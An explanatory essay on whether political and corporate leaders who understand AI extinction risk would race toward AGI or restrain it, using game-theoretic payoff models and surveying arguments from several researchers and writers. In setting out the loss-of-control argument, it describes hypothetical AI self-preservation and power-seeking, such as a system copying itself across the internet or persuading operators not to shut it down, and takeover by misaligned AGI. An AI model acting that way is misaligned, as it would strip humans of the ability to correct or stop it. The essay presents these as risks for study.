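# Whether leaders who understand AI existential risk would pursue AGI or limit it

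## The question and the terms it needs

Hundreds of AI researchers and several heads of AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The companies are still building it, and the governments of the leading countries have not stopped them. Whether a leader who fully understood the danger would act differently is disputed in AI governance, the study of how states and companies steer the technology. Some people expect such a leader to stop, while others expect the leader to speed up because a rival would otherwise build it first, because the gains look worth the risk, or because the leader trusts their own engineers to stay in control.

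Much advocacy depends on the answer. People who brief ministers about AI risk mostly hope to make them cautious. But a minister who learns that AI may become powerful enough to escape human control will probably also conclude that it may become powerful enough to defeat a rival's army. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race but grant that a state unaware of AI's military promise would have no motive to join one. Understanding the risk could therefore lead leaders either to pursue AGI or to limit it, so whether they understand it is a separate question from how that understanding affects their choices.

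### AGI, superintelligence and what could go wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with the phrase in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. Definitions still differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of that year, scored 57% on its tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) stays close to an older survey definition, the ability to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher standard,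 the ability to do most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. So two ministers may agree on every fact about today's systems, yet one may think AGI has arrived and the other that it is twenty years away.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition in 1998, and included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill among the fields (quoted in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*). Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence may follow soon after AGI, since AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. The argument about extinction mostly concerns superintelligence.

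An American official who mentions the risks of "super intelligence" may now mean anything from a chatbot's errors to human extinction. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the US government would replace "artificial" with "super", according to Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*, and a week later he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. The text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so it covers today's chatbots as well as any future machine. Trump's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a different definition, as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains, so the meaning may change again.

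An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction. An engineered disease that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild and pass better laws. They could not do so after an existential disaster, so a leader used to learning from crises may reason badly about existential risk.

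Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in a way people cannot reverse. Official definitions are a little looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), includes cases where people could regain control but only at extreme cost. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". None of these definitions requires extinction. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems need not be catastrophic, and that experts disagree about how likely any such loss is. A leader can therefore worry about losing control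 of a model without believing that everyone might die, or fear extinction through deliberate misuse of AI without worrying about loss of control.

### Racing and restraint

Racing means speeding up AI development to beat a rival, at some cost to safety. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a government programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of what they build. Past arms races carried the first two dangers, but not the danger of losing control to the weapon. Seeking a general lead in technology is a separate aim, and Katzke and Futerman note that a country can pursue it without rushing to build superintelligence.

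Unilateral restraint means slowing or stopping AGI development regardless of what rivals do, while conditional restraint means doing so only if rivals do the same. Conditional restraint depends heavily on verification, the ways one side can check that the other is keeping to an agreed limit. A president who offers to stop if China stops has promised conditional restraint, and can keep building at full speed until China responds.

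### Who the leaders are, and how far they understand

The leaders in question are heads of government, senior officials, legislators and heads of AI companies, and their powers differ greatly. A head of government can fund a national programme or sign a treaty. Senior officials decide which issues reach the head of government and carry out the resulting decisions. In the United States they now include the members of a "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Legislators can write a prohibition. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and a colleague in Congress have tried to do so with a bill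 to ban the development of superintelligence. The head of an AI company can halt the company's training runs, usually faster than any government could, but has no say over a competitor's.

"Understanding the risk" can mean four different things. At the lowest level, a leader has heard that some scientists say AI could kill everyone, but may group this claim with asteroid strikes and films about robots. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A leader could do so even after hearing the claim many times.

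A leader at the next grade can state the argument, which runs as follows. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, but they cannot tell from the behaviour which goals a system has acquired. More power, more resources and continued operation help with nearly any goal. A system far more capable than people could secure all of these, for instance by copying itself across the internet or persuading its operators not to switch it off. People would therefore have to correct any mistake before the system became that capable. Rendall and colleagues describe two common errors about this argument, the beliefs that AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous and that someone could always pull the plug. A leader who makes either error has not reached this grade, even if they have heard the argument's conclusion.

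The next level up is giving the argument a probability. Many politicians will agree that the risk is "real", but that word covers both one chance in a thousand and one chance in two, which call for different policies. The probability is hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Researchers don't agree on a number either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual median forecast for extinction at around 5%, and cites survey data in which between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disasters on a comparable scale. A leader could read all of this carefully and settle on 2% or on 30%.

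At the highest grade of understanding, that probability affects the leader's decisions. A leader who sincerely believes the risk is 30% has reached this grade only if believing it was 1% would have changed the budget, the negotiating position or the launch date. A leader who works through the odds and decides to race has reached it, and so has one who works through them and decides to stop. Counting only restraint as understanding would settle by definition whether leaders who understand the risk would limit AGI.

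A public statement alone does not show which of the four grades a person has reached. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It contains no argument, probability or promise, and according to the 2024 interim report it does not explicitly mention loss of control, so a person at any grade could sign it. Roussel and colleagues count it among the signs that the perceived harm of uncontrolled AI is rising. That may be right for the researchers who signed, but all three companies went on to build more capable models, so their heads may think the risk is low, may think it is high but that racing can reduce it, or may have no settled view.

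Leaders also have reasons to say more or less than they believe. An executive may play up the danger because it makes the product sound powerful, and a president may play it down to calm markets or avoid looking weak to a rival. Companies also disclose risks in a prospectus to guard against lawsuits, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the one for its share offering. Silence doesn't necessarily show a lack of concern, since a minister who has thought hard about the risk may keep it out of speeches because voters would find it strange. Statements are better evidence of belief when the speaker stands to lose something by making them, when the speaker says the same to investors as to legislators, or when private records later support them.

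### An illustration with two powers

Even the highest grade of understanding does not determine what a leader will do, as a small calculation with invented values shows. Two powers, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. A power that races alone and wins gets 100, and one that falls behind a rival who wins safely gets 40. If both hold back, each gets 80 unless there is a catastrophe, which still has a 2% chance of happening.

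Let d be the probability of catastrophe if one side races alone. If both race, they cut more corners, so the probability rises to d plus 5 percentage points, and each has an even chance of winning. The expected value of an outcome, meaning its worth weighted by its probability, then comes out as follows:

- If both hold back, each gets 0.98 × 80 = 78.4.
- If one races alone, the racer gets 100 × (1 − d) and the other gets 40 × (1 − d).
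- If both race, each gets 70 × (0.95 − d), because an even chance of 100 or 40 averages 70.

| Believed risk (d) | Both hold back | A races alone: value to A | B races alone: value to A | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.4 | 90 | 36 | 59.5 |
| 40% | 78.4 | 60 | 24 | 38.5 |
| 90% | 78.4 | 10 | 4 | 3.5 |

At 10%, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 90 by racing and 78.4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 59.5 by racing and 36 by holding back. B faces the same figures, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 59.5, although both would prefer the 78.4 they would get if neither raced.

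At 40%, A's best choice depends on what B does. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too, since 78.4 beats 60. If B races, A prefers to race, since 38.5 beats 24. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. At 90%, A should hold back even if B races, but the margin is small (4 against 3.5) and both prospects are terrible.

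The borders between these cases are the levels of d at which racing and holding back have equal value. Against a rival who holds back, racing is better until 100 × (1 − d) falls to 78.4, at d = 21.6%. Against a rival who races, racing is better until 70 × (0.95 − d) falls to 40 × (1 − d), at about 88.3%. Racing is therefore best whatever the rival does when d is below 21.6%, and holding back is best whatever the rival does when d is above about 88.3%. Between those levels, each side wants to match the other. Published models of an AI race use more variables, but Roussel and colleagues find similar regions, and Katzke and Futerman argue that informed states racing for superintelligence would be in a trust dilemma.

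The effect of understanding the risk therefore depends on how high the leader thinks it is and on what the leader expects the rival to do. In this example, a briefing that raises a president's estimate from 2% to 15% doesn't change the decision, because the president races at both figures. Raising the estimate from 15% to 40% makes restraint possible, but only if the rival seems likely to hold back too.

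Disagreements about informed leaders are often about one of the inputs to a calculation like this. Some are about whether leaders understand the danger, which here means what value they assign to d, and it matters that both leaders understand it. Suppose A's leader believes d is 40% and B's believes it is 10%. B will race whatever A does. A's leader foresees this and races as well, and an observer who saw only their conduct would think the two equally unaware of the danger. If A's leader believed d was 90%, A would hold back and B would race alone, and A's sacrifice would have lowered the probability of catastrophe by 5 points.

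They also differ over how leaders value the outcomes. Scoring a catastrophe as 0 makes it only 40 points worse than falling behind. If a leader scores it at −100 instead, the borders fall to 11.8% and 71.7%. At a believed risk of 15%, the figure Roussel and colleagues assign to racing in their own model, that leader wants to match the rival, while a leader with the original values would race regardless. Doubling the prize has the opposite effect. If winning alone is worth 200 and a catastrophe is again worth 0, racing is best whatever the rival does, up to a believed risk of 60.8%.

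The remaining disagreement is over whether leaders expect their rivals to hold back. With the original values, a leader who believes the risk is 25% does better by holding back only if they are at least 85% confident that the rival will too. The confidence needed falls to about 44% if the leader believes the risk is 40%, and to about 18% if they believe it is 60%.

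## The view that leaders who understood the risk would stop

In the two-power example, a leader who puts the risk at 90% does better by holding back even while the rival races. People who expect informed leaders to stop think the real situation is close to that case, and that leaders would see this if they looked. They argue that an AI nobody can control would be useless to its builder and would kill the leader's family, voters and everyone else. So even a leader who cared only about surviving and beating a rival would have enough reason not to build it.

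### A race that the AI might win

Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, made this argument in Time in 2023. In a classic arms race, two countries spend heavily on weapons and neither gains, but each keeps spending because the one that stops will lose. Either country could still win by getting ahead. Grace argued that with AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case rushing means losing. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that sprinting might break the ice, that another person, Bob, might sprint anyway, and that he would sprint more carefully than Bob.

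Grace wrote that whether going slowly is the better choice depends on how much safety it adds, how far one side's precautions protect everyone, and how bad it is to come second. It also depends on how much the danger rises when another party speeds up, and on how others respond. She added that the players' stakes can differ from society's. Few people care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the researchers and investors involved may care a great deal. An executive who would become famous by winning therefore has more to gain than most people, while facing the same risk of death.

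An obvious objection to this view is that AI companies are racing, and say so. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answered that people's behaviour doesn't show what is in their interest. She imagined several cities each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates for fear that an enemy will get the treasure first, even though any of the horses may be full of enemy agents. Seeing other cities do this is a poor reason to drag in the biggest horse. A commenter on the piece objected that a city which merely declines is still at the mercy of whoever succeeds, so a rational city either races as hard as possible or finds a way to stop the whole race. Grace can accept the second option, since she wants the competitors to coordinate, but the objection counts against simply sitting the race out.

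### Leaders who do not yet believe it

If restraint is in leaders' own interest, their showing so little of it needs explaining. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think most leaders don't yet believe the danger is real. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everyone. Raemon (2025) points out in *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book on the forum LessWrong, that this claim gives no date and would not apply if people learned to predict what their training runs produce.

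One of the book's online supplements, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, describes policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AIs under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem, so each group leaves it to the other. The supplement also reports an adviser's impression, from June 2025, that Congress mostly did not believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence, with important exceptions. A legislator who talks about winning the race may only mean building better chatbots.

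On this view, leaders would stop pursuing AGI once they believed the risk was real, which is why campaigns spend so much effort briefing legislators. The evidence is thin, consisting of impressions from meetings and the opinion of one unnamed adviser. Leaders' conduct doesn't show whether the view is right either, because that would require cases in which a leader's belief changed while the rivals and the rewards stayed the same.

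### What the case for racing already assumes

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. They grant the two assumptions that such a race depends on and ask what else follows from them. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that had it. For that, military capability would have to jump suddenly, because other states could keep pace with gradual gains. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate has not lost. The second assumption is that states are rational, put their own survival first and know what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman then derive three dangers:

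- **War.** If an American project would leave China defenceless and China knows it, China has reason to stop the project before it finishes, by sabotage, cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. The United States could avoid this if China were unaware of the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres and power supplies would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the American lead, which was supposed to leave time for safety work, would be gone.
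- **Loss of control.** A system that could overwhelm any foreign army could overwhelm its owner's army too. The sudden jump that makes the advantage decisive also leaves engineers little time to develop new controls, and controls that worked on weaker systems may fail. A race then moves people and money away from safety work.
- **Concentrated power.** Even if the AI obeys, the few people directing it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. That would make a coup much easier, so a president who races to protect democracy from China could end it at home.

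War and loss of control should frighten any leader, but one who expects to be among the few in charge may see concentrated power as a benefit. The risk of concentrated power gives a leader reason to hold back only if they value the constitution more than personal power, or doubt that they would be the one to keep that power.

With all three dangers counted, Katzke and Futerman model the situation as a trust dilemma. Each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both try. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it is more than about 11% confident that the other will too, so little trust is needed. The threshold is this low mainly because racing alone is worth so little. A leader who valued racing alone at 9 would need to be more than 50% confident.

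### Why even the likely winner might hold back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue that racing is in no actor's interest, including the likely winner's. They start with the payoffs as the racers see them, which form a prisoner's dilemma, and revise these payoffs in three steps. They warn that only the order of the payoff numbers matters.

| View of the payoffs | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Left behind |
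|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting more risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision rests on five separate routes to a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A misaligned AGI, one that does not act as its developers intend, could take over. Someone could use an obedient AGI to seize the world. A rival could start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could wear societies down until they collapse. Competition could also lead people to hand over power to AI gradually, without anyone choosing to lose it. Several of these routes need political remedies such as laws and treaties, and a race to build AGI leaves too little time to put them in place.

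The second revision is that getting ahead may be worth less than leaders assume, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone and a large one is hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the top level would stop a determined major state from stealing a model. A rival who couldn't steal the model could sabotage the data centre. They accept that AI might begin to improve itself and open up a large lead very quickly, but reply that such speed also makes humans more likely to lose control.

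After these two revisions, racing still does at least as well as holding back, whatever the rival does (3 against 3, and 1 against 0). Only the last revision, which adds the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The bold conclusion therefore depends on both how dangerous the race is and whether leaders can get cooperation. The paper takes no stand on how to respond to a rival who is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. They saw no true AGI race between governments in mid-2025, and they expect that cooperation would be far from unrealistic if the leading nations "come to understand the risks".

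### What Washington would do at 25%

In a comment on Raemon's post, the user davekasten wrote that if US officials genuinely believed the AI companies had a 25% chance of killing everyone, "FBI agents would rain out of the sky". Davekasten based this guess on general experience of Washington and wanted to check it by polling national security officials on which measures they would support at different probabilities of extinction. It is hard to get serving officials to answer such a poll. Former officials are easier to reach, but their answers may not predict what serving officials believe.

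Even if the guess is right, the government might not stop AGI. Agents who seized the companies' laboratories could hand them to the Pentagon, and a president might well conclude that the companies were too careless and the government should finish building AGI itself. The FBI also has no power over a laboratory in China. A useful poll would therefore ask officials separately about halting large training runs, taking over the companies and seeking a treaty. It would randomly vary the probability of catastrophe given to each official, and tell some that China was continuing and others that China had offered to stop. If support for a halt were much lower among those told that China was continuing, officials would be giving more weight to competition with China than to the risk.

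Officials risk little by answering a hypothetical question, though, and may endorse a halt that they would never defend in front of the president. Better evidence would be records of what governments did after their advisers warned of a substantial chance of disaster, or cases where a briefing raised a leader's estimate of the risk and policy then changed. In either case, researchers would need evidence of what leaders believed that is independent of what they did.

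### How high the believed risk has to be

The argument for stopping is strong when leaders believe catastrophe is almost certain, but at 10% or 20% it needs further support. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese domination no better than extinction. A government that cares only about national survival would then build, because 10% is less than 20%. It would decide not to build if it raised its estimate of losing control to 30%, or if an agreement cut the chance of China building to 5%. But if it were certain that China would build, the same reasoning would favour building at any risk short of 100%.

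The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which states race despite a high probability of catastrophe because defeat and the loss of sovereignty seem worse. Extinction would also end a state's sovereignty, so defeat is hardly worse in that respect. Racing makes sense to such a state mainly because defeat seems more likely than extinction.

The leader's values matter as well. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, answers the claim that a pause makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. In its model, nothing happens if nobody builds. Winning is worth W, losing to a rival's obedient AI costs W, and doom costs D. If q is the chance that the winner loses control, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than nobody building when

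q > W ÷ (W + D).

That threshold is 50% if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. If a rival is keeping to a halt, a leader who believes the risk is 20% would do the same only if doom seemed more than four times as bad as winning seemed good. Otherwise the leader would still prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race, but would prefer building alone to both.

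This result applies when the rival holds back. If the rival builds, joining in is better in this model at every risk below 100%, because a second project changes who might win but adds no danger. This assumes that the first superintelligence would defeat or prevent any later one. If a second project does add danger, as Grace's list allows, the answer can be very different. Suppose each project has an independent chance q of killing everyone, whichever finishes first. Joining the race then raises the risk of doom by q(1 − q), and the leader does better by holding back alone once q is above W ÷ D. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is about 11%. In a comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post's author agrees that unilateral restraint can be best over a wide range of risks if a loser's AI could also cause doom. Whether a leader facing a 20%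 risk should stop alone may therefore depend on whether one safe superintelligence would protect the world from a badly built second one, a technical question that few briefings are likely to cover.

Raemon quotes Soares as finding it strange that people who believe the risk is 25% and keep building don't also say the world would be better off if everyone, themselves included, were stopped. They could say so without hypocrisy while still building, if they thought they were more careful than the next company. This defends the prediction that informed leaders would try to stop everyone, which is weaker than the original prediction that they would stop. How they could trust a rival to stop is a question of verification. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher commenting on the same post, thought the book's near-certainty was unreasonable, but that a risk above 20% was highly defensible and enough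 to support many of the book's conclusions.

### Leaders who expect to stay in control

A leader can also accept all the warnings about uncontrolled AI and still build AGI because they expect their own engineers to control it. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in that discussion, suggests that the first AIs able to replace human researchers may be much easier to align than a superintelligence, and that they could then work out how to align their successors. A president who found this convincing might put the risk of losing control at 5% without misunderstanding the danger.

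Katzke and Futerman would answer that AI progress fast enough to give one side a decisive advantage would also be dangerous, because engineers would have very little time to keep up with it. If AI improves slowly enough for engineers to keep up, rivals can keep up too, and no one gains a decisive advantage. A leader who expects both a decisive victory and an orderly development process is probably too optimistic about one of them.

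Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a safety test is useful only if someone can stop when the result is bad, and that a race removes this option. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Greenblatt's plan also needs that time. When another commenter told him that AIs were very unlikely to do so much alignment work unless development slowed first, he disagreed with "very unlikely", but said he had not analysed the question properly and expected to conclude that the risk was higher.

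Solving alignment would also remove only one of the five routes to catastrophe. If each route had an independent 5% chance, the total risk would be about 23%, and perfect alignment would lower it to about 19%. A leader could reject those figures, and one who expects to control the AI may think some of the other risks are manageable. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky both know the argument for loss of control in detail but disagree about how likely it is, so a president who understood it equally well could side with either.

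## The view that leaders who understand the risk race because rivals will

Some people expect that even a president who agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger of AGI would race to build it, perhaps with great reluctance, if China were going to build it anyway. They argue that an American halt would leave most of the danger in place, because an AI that escaped control in China would threaten Americans too. A halt would also give up the American lead. Suppose a Chinese project running alone carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and a two-sided race carries 25%. By dropping out, the United States would reduce the risk by five percentage points and be certain to lose the race.

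### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who spent a year at OpenAI working on how to control future AI, made the fullest case of this kind in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. In *Superalignment*, he calls the control of AI much smarter than people an unsolved technical problem and writes that failure could easily be catastrophic. The usual method of training an AI to behave relies on people rating its outputs, and it stops working once people can no longer judge those outputs. If an AI wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a human rater couldn't tell whether the code contained a security hole. He also thinks the step from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI might take less than a year.

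Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can solve the problem anyway. His plan, like Greenblatt's, is to make the first slightly superhuman systems trustworthy and have them do the rest of the research. He calls himself "not a doomer" and expects new weapons of mass death to be a greater existential risk than misaligned AI. But he can state the argument for loss of control in detail, so his advice to race doesn't come from ignorance of it.

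Aschenbrenner bases this advice on how he thinks superintelligence would change the balance of power. In *The free world must prevail*, he compares the change to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly. He thinks superintelligence would probably defeat nuclear deterrence as well, because new sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles.

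He also thought China could catch up. It could already make good enough chips, and in the previous decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American laboratories were so insecure that China could steal their methods, or the finished AI itself. He thought the Chinese government had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, but predicted that rapid progress would change that.

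Aschenbrenner calls an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that two governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain from it, and that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each would then be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so that neither could gain much from a secret crash programme. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be more like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, where the first to cheat would gain an enormous advantage.

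So he wants democracies to get far enough ahead that they have time to be careful. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months at a critical point or give much of its computing power to safety research, but a two-month lead would be too short for either. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for limits on its spread. *Parting Thoughts*, the last essay in the series, lists "America must lead" among the core tenets of what he calls AGI realism.

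The plan only makes the world safer if the leader uses the lead to improve safety, and a president who has just mobilised the country to win may find that hard. It also requires China to trust a promise that the United States could later break without consequences. The argument against treaties is stronger, but it rests on the risk of cheating. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that how bad it would be to lose has no effect on whether a mutual halt is stable, because nobody can lose a race while both sides have stopped. A president who dreads a Chinese victory more than anything could therefore keep to such a halt, but would need to be surer that China was keeping to it too.

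### How rivalry lowers precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an earlier, mathematical version of Aschenbrenner's claim that a close race forces both sides to be careless. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

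A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities differ so widely that a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

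Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams then choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

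s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n).

The level of precautions, s, can't exceed 1, so any result above 1 means complete safety. More enmity and more teams lower s, while a larger μ raises it.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its precautions depend on its lead, Δ, over the second team. The second team could overtake by cutting its precautions to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It has no reason to overtake when the two payoffs are equal, so the leader can take precautions of s = Δ ÷ e. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows precautions of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows precautions of 0.6, and the risk is 40%. This supports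 Aschenbrenner's point that a longer lead allows more safety, but it also means that hostility between the teams reduces the precautions a given lead allows.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take more risks than strong ones. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following risks of disaster for a few examples.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
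|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Halving the enmity between two racing teams makes the race safer in every case compared, and so does making skill matter more. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in these cases. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a larger field is then more likely to include a team strong enough to win without taking risks with safety.

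The race is more dangerous when teams know their own capability, or everyone's, than when they know neither. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on enmity, as the second row shows. But knowing how far a rival has got is different from knowing how dangerous AI is. Every team in this model knows exactly how much risk goes with each level of precautions, and two well-informed enemies still run a 67% risk.

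In the model, teams cannot choose to leave AGI unbuilt. A team can choose complete safety, but that means building a perfectly safe AI slowly, which may not be possible in reality. The results therefore concern how careful informed leaders would be during a race, and can't show whether they would agree to call it off.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

David Tan, a finance researcher, studied a starker decision: whether to deploy an AGI at all when its expected value is negative. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) has two states, each of which could deploy an AGI worth V to its owner, at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI does what its owner wants. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D, whichever of them deployed. More time for safety research raises π. V moves up and down over time like a share price, but this has no effect on the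 main result. The losing state gets a share S of the benefits, which Tan takes to be close to zero. With S at zero, the expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state prefers to deploy when πV > I, which means V must exceed I ÷ π. Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. If the state considered only whether deployment had a positive expected value, it would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π, the survival threshold. In the "suicide region" between these thresholds, each state would deploy an AGI that it expects to leave it worse off than if nobody had deployed one.

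In an invented case where π is 80%, I is 10, D is 1,000 and V is 100, deploying first is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and letting the rival deploy is worth −200. The state therefore deploys, even though it expects to lose 130. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, so that D rises to 10,000, the payoffs become −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying is still better by the same 70. The preemption threshold stays at 12.5 while the survival threshold rises from 262.5 to 2,512.5, which makes the suicide region much wider. A planner who counted both states' losses would be more cautious than either state alone and, with D at 1,000, would wait until V reached 512.5.

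Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives as long as its rival waits too, so it neither gains nor loses much by waiting. The damage from a nuclear war then counts only against striking first, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race he describes, waiting offers no protection, because the rival deploys and everyone shares the result.

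If this is right, teaching leaders that AGI is more dangerous than they thought would not slow them down. Tan draws the same conclusion about "warning shots", disasters short of extinction that many people hope would frighten governments into cooperating. A warning shot might convince both states that D was larger, but D has no effect on the decision. He also cites Growiec and Prettner, who reach a similar conclusion through a different argument, that people who expect extinction become more impatient and spend less on preventing it.

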